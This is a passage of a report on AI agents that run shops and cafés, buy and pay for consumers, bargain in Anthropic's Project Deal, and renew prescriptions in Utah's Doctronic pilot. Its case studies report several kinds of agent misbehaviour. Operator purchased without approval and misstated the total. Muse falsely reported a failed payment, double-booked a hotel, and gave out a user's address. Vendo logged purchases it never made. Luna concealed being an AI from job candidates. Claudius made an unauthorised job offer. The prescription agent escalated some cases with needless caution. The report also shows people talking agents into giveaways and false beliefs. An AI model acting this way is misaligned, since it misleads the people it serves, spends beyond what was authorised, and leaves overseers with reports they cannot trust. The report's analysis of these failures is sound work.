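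These profits don't show that such a shop could cover all its costs. It operated rent-free in its customers' workplace, and people from Andon Labs and Anthropic stocked the shelves. Anthropic doesn't mention charging the business for this labour or for running the models.

### What made the difference

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same few months and never ran the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old tools. The design therefore can't show how much each change contributed, although some details offer clues.

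The case for the tools and procedures is the most direct. Claudius had lost money on the cubes because it quoted prices without cost information. In phase two, it could access its costs and had to do the research. Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes. But an agent also has to use the information it has, and a better model may have been more likely to do so. Sonnet 3.7 had information that its Coke Zero was competing with free cans but kept the price at $3.

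The loss on the hats suggests that showing an agent its costs doesn't always stop it from selling below them. Software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented that loss and the earlier one on the cubes, however persuasive the customer was. The simulated bank had a similar safeguard, which blocked account changes until after an identity check.

The manager agent, Seymour Cash, probably contributed little. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop money. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, and Anthropic had improved the agents' instructions, so even the fall in discounts may have had other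 causes.

Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. In one message it gave the quarterly target as $15,000 and revenue so far as $2,649.20, but miscalculated the difference by $63.55. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suggests that the business may have made money despite having Seymour Cash as chief executive.

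Clothius was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job with its own tools. It even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, though this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver. New products, new branches and new equipment could have raised profits even if the agent got no better at running the shop.

### Onions, wages and a false election

The agents in phase two handled honest customers well but were still easy to mislead. One employee asked to set a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash praised the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop.

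Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans contracts of this kind, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. The deal was also a poor one, because suppliers were charging between 50 and 80 cents, so the shop could have lost up to $60, and the terms included no fee for taking that risk.

When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases the agent stopped only because a colleague happened to know the rule. A returns agent can consult a written policy, but a written policy for a small shop would probably not cover subjects such as onion futures.

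Claudius also believed people too readily. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee said that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then changed the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected to run the business. Anthropic's staff had to restore Seymour Cash. Agents in the simulated bank similarly paid out on disputes that customers falsely claimed had been approved.

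Anthropic attributes many of these failures to training that rewards helpfulness. It says the models made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. That tendency is often welcome in customer service, where the company has already decided what the customer may have. But an agent that sets the prices itself can give away the company's profit by being agreeable.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the phase-one and phase-two set-ups in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. The steady profits in Anthropic's offices therefore depended partly on customers who had stopped trying to cheat.

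### Andon Market

Andon Labs considered the vending machines a success. In its launch announcement for the next project, reproduced in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company wrote that running one had become "too easy" for the best models. It took a three-year lease on a shop on Union Street in San Francisco and told an agent called Luna, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened to the public on 10 April 2026.

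Luna had $100,000, a debit card and internet access. Rent was $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three-year lease, so the shop would need substantial sales to survive. Luna found painters, commissioned a mural, designed a logo, chose the stock, and interviewed and hired staff. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' announcement, notes that Luna did not tell some candidates it was an AI when it thought saying so would make them less likely to take the job.

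Early visitors found many candles, a $28 mug and no price tags, according to the Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It had also muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. Less than two weeks after opening, the business had lost $13,000.

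Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). By mid-September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

The shop's full losses are probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves only $2,500 for wages, stock and running the model. Sales were too low to cover the rest of those costs, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills separately.

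### What people still do

Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases. The company also signed the lease and legally employs the shop's workers, which guarantees their pay whatever Luna does. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, therefore exaggerates when he describes its shops as having no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

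The workers open the shop, stock the shelves and watch for thieves. According to Slashdot, one clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a stray coaster and asking him to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off.

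The shop's first dismissal, in August, shows how much Luna relied on people even for a management decision. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs finally told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

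Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna's patience looks like another case of eagerness to please, this time towards an employee, but Stan's account suggests that poor memory mattered at least as much.

### A café in Stockholm

Memory was also a problem at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and set up accounts with wholesalers. But on some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

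Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested to the Associated Press that Mona no longer had a record of earlier orders once they had dropped out of its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). This could explain repeated orders, but probably not the 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded, according to Andon Labs' own report (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The report adds that the baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for customers to see.

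PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported cheerfully on the first two weeks. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700, around $200 a day, and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Ten sales would have to average about $20 each to match the early daily revenue. On many days, the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more.

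Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had trouble with many orders at once. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked it to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it was harder to fool than Claudius had been. But it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

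### What a few unusual shops can show

These experiments are good at revealing failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the one involving an election for chief executive. But each shop ran only once, with one agent and no human manager for comparison, so the results can't show how often such failures happen or how an agent compares with a person. Petersson told Lichtenberg that he doubts people could run a vending machine much better than the agent, but Project Vend provides no evidence for or against this.

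Andon Market's losses don't prove that Luna is a bad shopkeeper either. Many people would struggle to make a profit from a gift shop with a rent of $7,500 a month. Andon Labs also made the job harder by leaving off price tags, so customers had to ask Luna for prices over a telephone handset. The SFGate reporter had to use the handset to buy a can of Olipop, a soft drink, because the clerk at the counter wasn't allowed to sell it, and Luna first replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

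The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees set out to trick Claudius and most people buying a drink at work would not. But an online shop open to everyone would attract some people who would try, and a single discount code could spread to thousands of customers. The newsroom test may therefore be a better guide to an online shop than to a staffed one.

Curiosity also brings in customers who wouldn't otherwise come. Luna acknowledged this 13 days after the opening in a post, *On Running a Real Business*, and predicted that interest in the AI would not sustain a three-year lease. The café's falling sales fit that prediction, although a poor menu or the season could also explain them.

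Both companies have products to sell, since Anthropic sells the models and Andon Labs announced Pion in September, a platform that lets other people have agents run a business. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up. But the two companies have published many of the embarrassing details themselves, so their accounts of failure are easier to trust than Petersson's forecast that AI could run a company like Walmart within about two years.

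Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, so the shop's record is weak evidence of what Claude Fable 5.2 could do. In a more informative trial, agents and human managers would each run several similar shops with the same budgets and ordinary price tags, and every shop would be charged for its rent, labour and computing.

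## Agents that shop and pay for a customer

Unlike Claudius and Luna, which spent a company's money, an agent that works for a shopper spends the shopper's own, often with a card already saved on a shop's website. In February 2025, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser to carry out tasks, and described the result in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

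### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave it his address. To search, it needed his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. On Mercato it found eggs for $5.99, but the site had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

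A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had spent $31.43 on an order of a dozen eggs: $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, $3 for priority and 25 cents for a bag. It reported the order only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68.

According to Futurism, OpenAI said at Operator's launch that the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, but didn't give a cause. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only case.

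OpenAI also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. This suggests that the model itself decided when to ask. If so, one bad decision was enough to spend the money, because the login and card were valid and Instacart had no reason to refuse the order.

### From the request to the return

An agent's first possible mistake is to misunderstand the request. Fowler wanted to know a price, but Operator placed an order. The word "cheapest" was also ambiguous. Four cartons from Mercato would have cost $23.96 before fees, possibly less than one carton from Instacart, but Fowler would have had 48 eggs. If the agent explains its plan before acting, the customer can correct a misunderstanding like this without losing money.

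The agent then compares offers, and it can misread them. When Fowler asked Operator for a cheaper internet plan, it reported one for $13 a month, but the website showed a plan costing $13 less than the $68 he was paying. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right. It also found in the small print that the price would later rise by $16, which made the plan a bad deal.

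Shoppers are less likely to notice a good offer that the agent never considered. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which products Muse, Meta's personal agent, can choose from, and that shoppers can't see how it ranks them. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT could rank a shop above others selling the same product because the shop offered payment inside ChatGPT. An agent can easily redo a poor comparison, but a customer who sees only the winning offer has little reason to ask it to.

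Filling a basket is usually harmless, but some shops reserve goods while they are in a customer's basket. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a test by The Verge in which Muse held ten items for hours at The RealReal, a luxury resale site, by repeatedly renewing 20-minute reservations, without buying any. The user could have released the items at any time, but each was one of a kind, so nobody else could buy it while Muse held it.

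Confirmation is the customer's last chance to correct a mistake for free, but it helps only if the agent describes the purchase accurately. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve eggs for $19.68, he might have agreed and still paid $31.43.

Once the agent has paid, the customer usually needs help from the seller or the bank to undo a mistake. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of a story in The Information, describes a reporter who asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When the reporter showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had made two bookings for the same stay, and the hotel's staff had to cancel one to save the reporter another $408 plus taxes and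 fees.

An agent can also help a customer get money back. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the customer buys it. The company's personal agent notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the customer approves. But a return is also a state-changing action, and an agent that picks the wrong order could send back something the customer wants to keep. Some purchases can't be returned at all, and few grocers would accept a return of eggs.

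### Checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it let people buy a product without leaving a ChatGPT conversation and required them to agree explicitly to each step. When a customer pressed "Buy", ChatGPT sent the order to the shop, which could accept or decline it. The shop then took the payment through its usual provider and delivered the goods. In December, Instacart began offering grocery checkout this way.

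The feature reached only select merchants. In March 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360, OpenAI moved away from its own checkout towards apps that retailers offer inside ChatGPT, along with a connection to Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. The change appeared to give retailers more control over their data. OpenAI still offers payment inside the chat to some marketplaces as a trial, but its guidance recommends that most developers send customers to the shop's own site to pay.

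### What Dots and Muse may buy

OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in September 2026. OpenAI's are called Dots, and Meta's is called Muse. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. Both companies' agents can continue a task after the user closes the app.

On 13 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which gave Dots a way to pay. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), the wallet was first available to Pro subscribers in the United States, then to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan from 2 December.

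The customer adds a card to the wallet once. Before each purchase, the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token is a stand-in for the card, with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

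A Dot therefore can't use the wallet to buy even a carton of eggs without asking, because it would have no token to pay with. The block on account changes in the simulated bank worked on the same principle, whereas Operator's safeguard depended on the agent deciding to ask.

This protection covers only payments through the wallet. Ortiz reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and a customer may have a card saved on one of those sites, as Fowler did at Instacart. A purchase with that card might not need a token from the wallet, and the customer would then again depend on the agent to ask first.

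When Meta launched Muse in Britain, it said that Muse also needs separate approval for each purchase, even from a connected shop with a saved payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* reports that in November Walmart gave Muse its own profile for shopping there, with a spending limit that the customer sets. If Meta's approval rule applies at Walmart too, the limit is an extra safeguard, and Muse still needs approval for purchases below it.

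OpenAI expects to loosen its rule that agents must ask the user before buying. Constantin reports that the company foresees users handing purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods. This would save users more effort, but they would discover mistakes after paying for them.

Some companies refuse to deal with these agents. Shopify has opened its checkout to Muse, but Amazon blocks it (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for fraud and decline or cancel it. A customer who uses an agent may therefore miss a better offer from a shop that doesn't accept agents.

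### A stranger at the door

An agent can commit its user to things that rules about purchases don't cover. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Matt Robb of Toronto used Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Muse had implied that he was at home, but he was out when the buyer arrived. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

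Meta began an investigation, and at first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported that Robb had a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages. He had expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Muse may therefore have acted within the setting but done something Robb would have refused. Robb could cancel the sale, but the buyer would still have his address.

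### How a payment mandate works

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a customer allows an agent to spend. It is meant to let the agent buy things without asking each time. Suppose a customer uses a phone to sign a mandate for up to $40 at one grocery shop before Friday. The agent presents the mandate with its order, and the shop and the card network check that the signature is genuine and the payment falls within the terms. If the agent tries to spend $45 or pay another shop, the payment fails. The record remains in case of a dispute.

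OpenAI's payment protocol, introduced with Instant Checkout, works on a similar principle but covers one purchase at a time. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI prepares a single payment request based on what the customer has chosen, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The shop's payment provider returns a token, and OpenAI passes it to the shop, which uses it to collect the money. Each token is valid only for a particular merchant and amount, according to VentureBeat. Google announced its own standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, in the same month.

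Limits like these stop an agent from overspending and make a stolen token nearly useless elsewhere. They also help a shop deal with agents it doesn't know. Wilson (2026) points out in *Your next customer may be an AI agent* that a business may recognise an agent without knowing whether the customer has authorised it to act. A mandate can show whether the customer has authorised a payment.

A mandate can't ensure that the agent has chosen the right item. The $40 grocery mandate would have allowed Operator's $31.43 egg order. A mandate for a dozen eggs at no more than $10, including delivery, would have stopped it. But customers can set such a tight limit only if they already know roughly what the item should cost, which is often what they want the agent to find out.

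A single-use payment token would also make it harder for an agent to book a hotel room twice on one approval. But a customer who hears that the first payment failed may well approve a second.

Customers using ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's usual protection for eligible disputes, such as over a defective item. The wallet also keeps a record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy, which should help if the agent bought something else. However, if a customer approved the wrong item without reading the screen properly, the shop could use the record as evidence of consent.

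### Project Deal: bargaining for 69 employees

At a supermarket, an agent can only accept the price or look elsewhere. Second-hand goods often have no fixed price, so an agent's bargaining skill can save or cost its user money. Anthropic tested this in December 2025 by running a marketplace for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026).

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings on Slack, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals without checking with anyone. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend giving agents this much freedom in the real world.

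Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know which model represented them or which run was real. After they filled in a survey, Anthropic revealed that the real run was one of the two that used only Opus, and the employees exchanged the goods.

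In that run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented the purchase, since the price was within his budget.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Some gaps were much larger. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold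 the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

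The price differences are better established than the claim that people can't perceive them, because a survey of 28 people could easily miss a modest preference. People may also have noticed the $2.50 and not cared about it. A customer who sees one result from one agent would have even less information than these employees, who saw the outcomes of all four runs.

The employees traded with colleagues using money from their employer, and some asked their agents to be nice. Agents might behave differently against a business that tries to exploit them. Anthropic made both models and benefits if people conclude that a better model is worth paying for. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the Opus users simply had better things to sell.

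Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay significantly less. At least in this market, people with the weaker model couldn't make up for it by asking their agent to be tougher.

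## Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an agent built by Doctronic, a health technology company, decide whether to renew prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in such decisions. Mistakes here can be more serious than buying the wrong snowboard, because a wrong renewal can keep a patient on a drug that has become dangerous.

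### What Utah waived

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company while the state monitors how the company's product performs. Its contract with Doctronic is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but all the parties signed it in October 2025. The contract was to last 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

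Under the contract, Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its agent renews a prescription in the agreed way. The division also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the agent handled. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue. The office can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its agent accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about.

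The agent is allowed to renew about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It isn't allowed to renew controlled substances, injections or short courses of antibiotics. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

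### From the identity check to the pharmacy

The contract sets out these steps:

1. Doctronic tells the patient that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data, and where they can complain.
2. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
3. The patient sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't, the process stops.
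4. The agent looks the patient up in Surescripts, a service that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If there is a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
5. The agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any lab tests that were due.
6. The agent compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.
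7. An approved renewal goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Only the last step changes anything outside Doctronic's own systems, so a doctor's approval at that step can still prevent a mistake.

The third and fourth steps check the patient's statements against a label and a pharmacy record. The questions in the fifth step matter most medically, but the agent has to rely almost entirely on the patient's answers.

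### Three phases with less and less checking

At the start of the pilot, a doctor has to approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pilot is then supposed to move to checks after renewals are sent, and finally to doctors reviewing only a sample of cases. Officials and the company have since described these phases differently from the contract.

| | Contract | Later descriptions |
|---|---|---|
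| Phase one | A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | A doctor approves the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug |
| Phase two | A doctor reviews every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, after it has gone out | The company checks 10% of cases |
| Phase three | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sampling |

A state spokesperson quoted by MedPage Today (2026) gave the later description of phase one, which makes the phase much longer. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class had finished the phase.

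Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the 10% figure for phase two. If each of the 1,000 patients renewed one prescription, doctors would check about 100 renewals instead of all 1,000. In April, the state still said that in phase two a clinician must review prescriptions soon after the agent issues them, with random sampling only in phase three.

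In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). About a month later, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The pilot was still running on 1 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), so the state has presumably extended it past the original 12 months. That article doesn't give the pilot's phase, and it is unclear whether a doctor still approves every renewal.

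The state has also arranged for outsiders to check the company's figures. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, lists an independent evaluation as "initiated". *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state announced outside evaluators and a group of new health pilots in October.

Utah's own officials seem to doubt the value of the later checks. On 24 November, the AI office published a draft law on AI in medicine. Nonalgorithmic explains that, under the draft, neither checking a sample of outputs nor checking an output after it has reached the patient counts as "meaningful review". The draft would allow systems that rely on such checks only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

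### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

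Out of 100 requests, that comes to roughly the following:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Agent recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Agent recommended renewal and neither doctor found it appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| Agent escalated and the doctor agreed | 19 |
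| Agent escalated and the doctor found this overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with the agent in about 85 of 100 cases. In nine more, the agent may have sent a patient to a doctor unnecessarily. The remaining six or seven matter most for safety, because the agent would have sent those renewals to the pharmacy if no doctor had been checking. At that rate, 1,000 requests would lead to about 65 renewals that a first doctor would have held back, including about 22 that a second doctor would not have approved either.

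Most of these renewals might have done no harm, since a doctor who asks for a recent lab result may find that it is normal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk in each case where its agent and a doctor disagreed, and it rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate".

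The precision of these percentages also depends on the number of cases, which neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives. Fierce Healthcare says only that the sample was small. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, a result of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. Dangerous mistakes should be much rarer than disagreements, so a small sample could easily contain none.

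### How 91% became 97%

The state also reports that doctors found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. A renewal counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it, but the second doctor reviewed only the 9% of cases where the first had asked for more information. The second review could therefore raise the figure but not lower it.

Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91, and the second approved about six more after the first had hesitated. If the two doctors were equally strict, each should hesitate about as often over renewals the other would approve, so a second doctor would probably have questioned about six of the 91. On this estimate, at least one doctor would accept 97 of the 100 renewals, but both would accept only about 85.

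The two doctors would disagree with each other about 12 times in 100, while the agent and the first doctor disagreed nine times in 100. This fits the state's remark in its slides that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The estimate is rough, since a second doctor who knows that a colleague had doubts may be stricter or more lenient than usual. But it suggests that some of the disagreements reflect differences of medical opinion rather than errors by the agent.

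### What agreement with doctors can't show

Renewal decisions have no established correct answers, so the pilot uses doctors' opinions as the standard. This tests reasonably well whether the agent can decide on a renewal from a given set of facts, but it does little to show whether the agent has the right facts.

Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. A blood test last month showed that her kidneys have become much weaker, but she hasn't heard the result. The pharmacy record shows only that she has collected metformin on time for years. She tells the agent that nothing has changed, and it recommends a renewal. The reviewing doctor reads the same answers and pharmacy record and agrees, so the renewal counts as a success in the pilot.

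The agreement rates of 91% and 97% would be the same even if five of the 72 recommended renewals had a hidden problem like this. Alan Smith, a doctor who chairs the state's medical board, raised this weakness at a meeting in May. According to the minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026), he said that the AI can only be as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out, intentionally or not.

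Doctronic's contract says reviewers should evaluate, among other things, how accurately the agent takes a patient's history. A doctor who reads the conversation can tell whether the agent failed to ask about side effects, but would need to contact the patient or see other records to know whether the patient's answer was true.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to move to the next phase. They held back 9% of the recommended renewals, so they weren't simply approving everything. But their finding that 31% of escalations were overly cautious also favours the company, because it supports letting the agent approve more. That finding has the same weakness as the agreement rate, because an escalation can look unnecessary to a doctor when the problem is missing from the file.

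Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could spare up to nine patients in 100 an unnecessary wait, but the agent might also approve renewals for some of the 19 it was right to send to a doctor. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state says that reducing overcaution would improve access to care "but we aren't rushing to see that happen". If Doctronic retunes the agent, the agreement rates from the first five months will no longer describe the system in use.

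Doctronic had cited a higher figure when it applied for the pilot. In its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, its AI's treatment plans aligned with the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, although their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. The patients had new complaints, so the study is weak evidence about renewals.

A stronger test would give independent doctors each patient's full medical record, let them question the patient, and hide the agent's decision until they had made their own. The state could also follow patients for some months and compare them with similar people who renewed their prescriptions as usual. Its original plans include measuring health outcomes, but mostly in later phases, when fewer doctors will be checking the agent's decisions.

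### A pharmacy record is not a medical history

The state examined the problem of missing information in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. The office calls the Surescripts data a "fill record", because it shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full electronic health record from the patient's usual clinic may also include:

- lab results, such as tests of the kidneys, liver or thyroid
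- blood pressure and heart rate over time
- new diagnoses the patient may not mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant
- a bad reaction to a single dose
- notes from a recent visit or hospital stay, which may show that a doctor stopped the drug although the prescription still looks active.

The office argues that many ordinary renewals also rest on limited information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Doctors who work by video often renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Pharmacists in most states can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records if they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, such a refill can cover 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

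Demanding perfection from the agent would be unfair if doctors routinely renew prescriptions after a glance, but the office acknowledges that good national data on how closely doctors review renewals are scarce. Without such data, nobody can say whether holding back two or seven renewals in 100 is better or worse than usual practice.

The office also concedes that its comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, but an agent that communicates by text can do neither. Emergency treatment is also usually brief, whereas patients may take a drug for a long-term illness for years while their kidney function, blood pressure or other medicines change. The office itself says that missing information matters most for the kind of patient this pilot serves.

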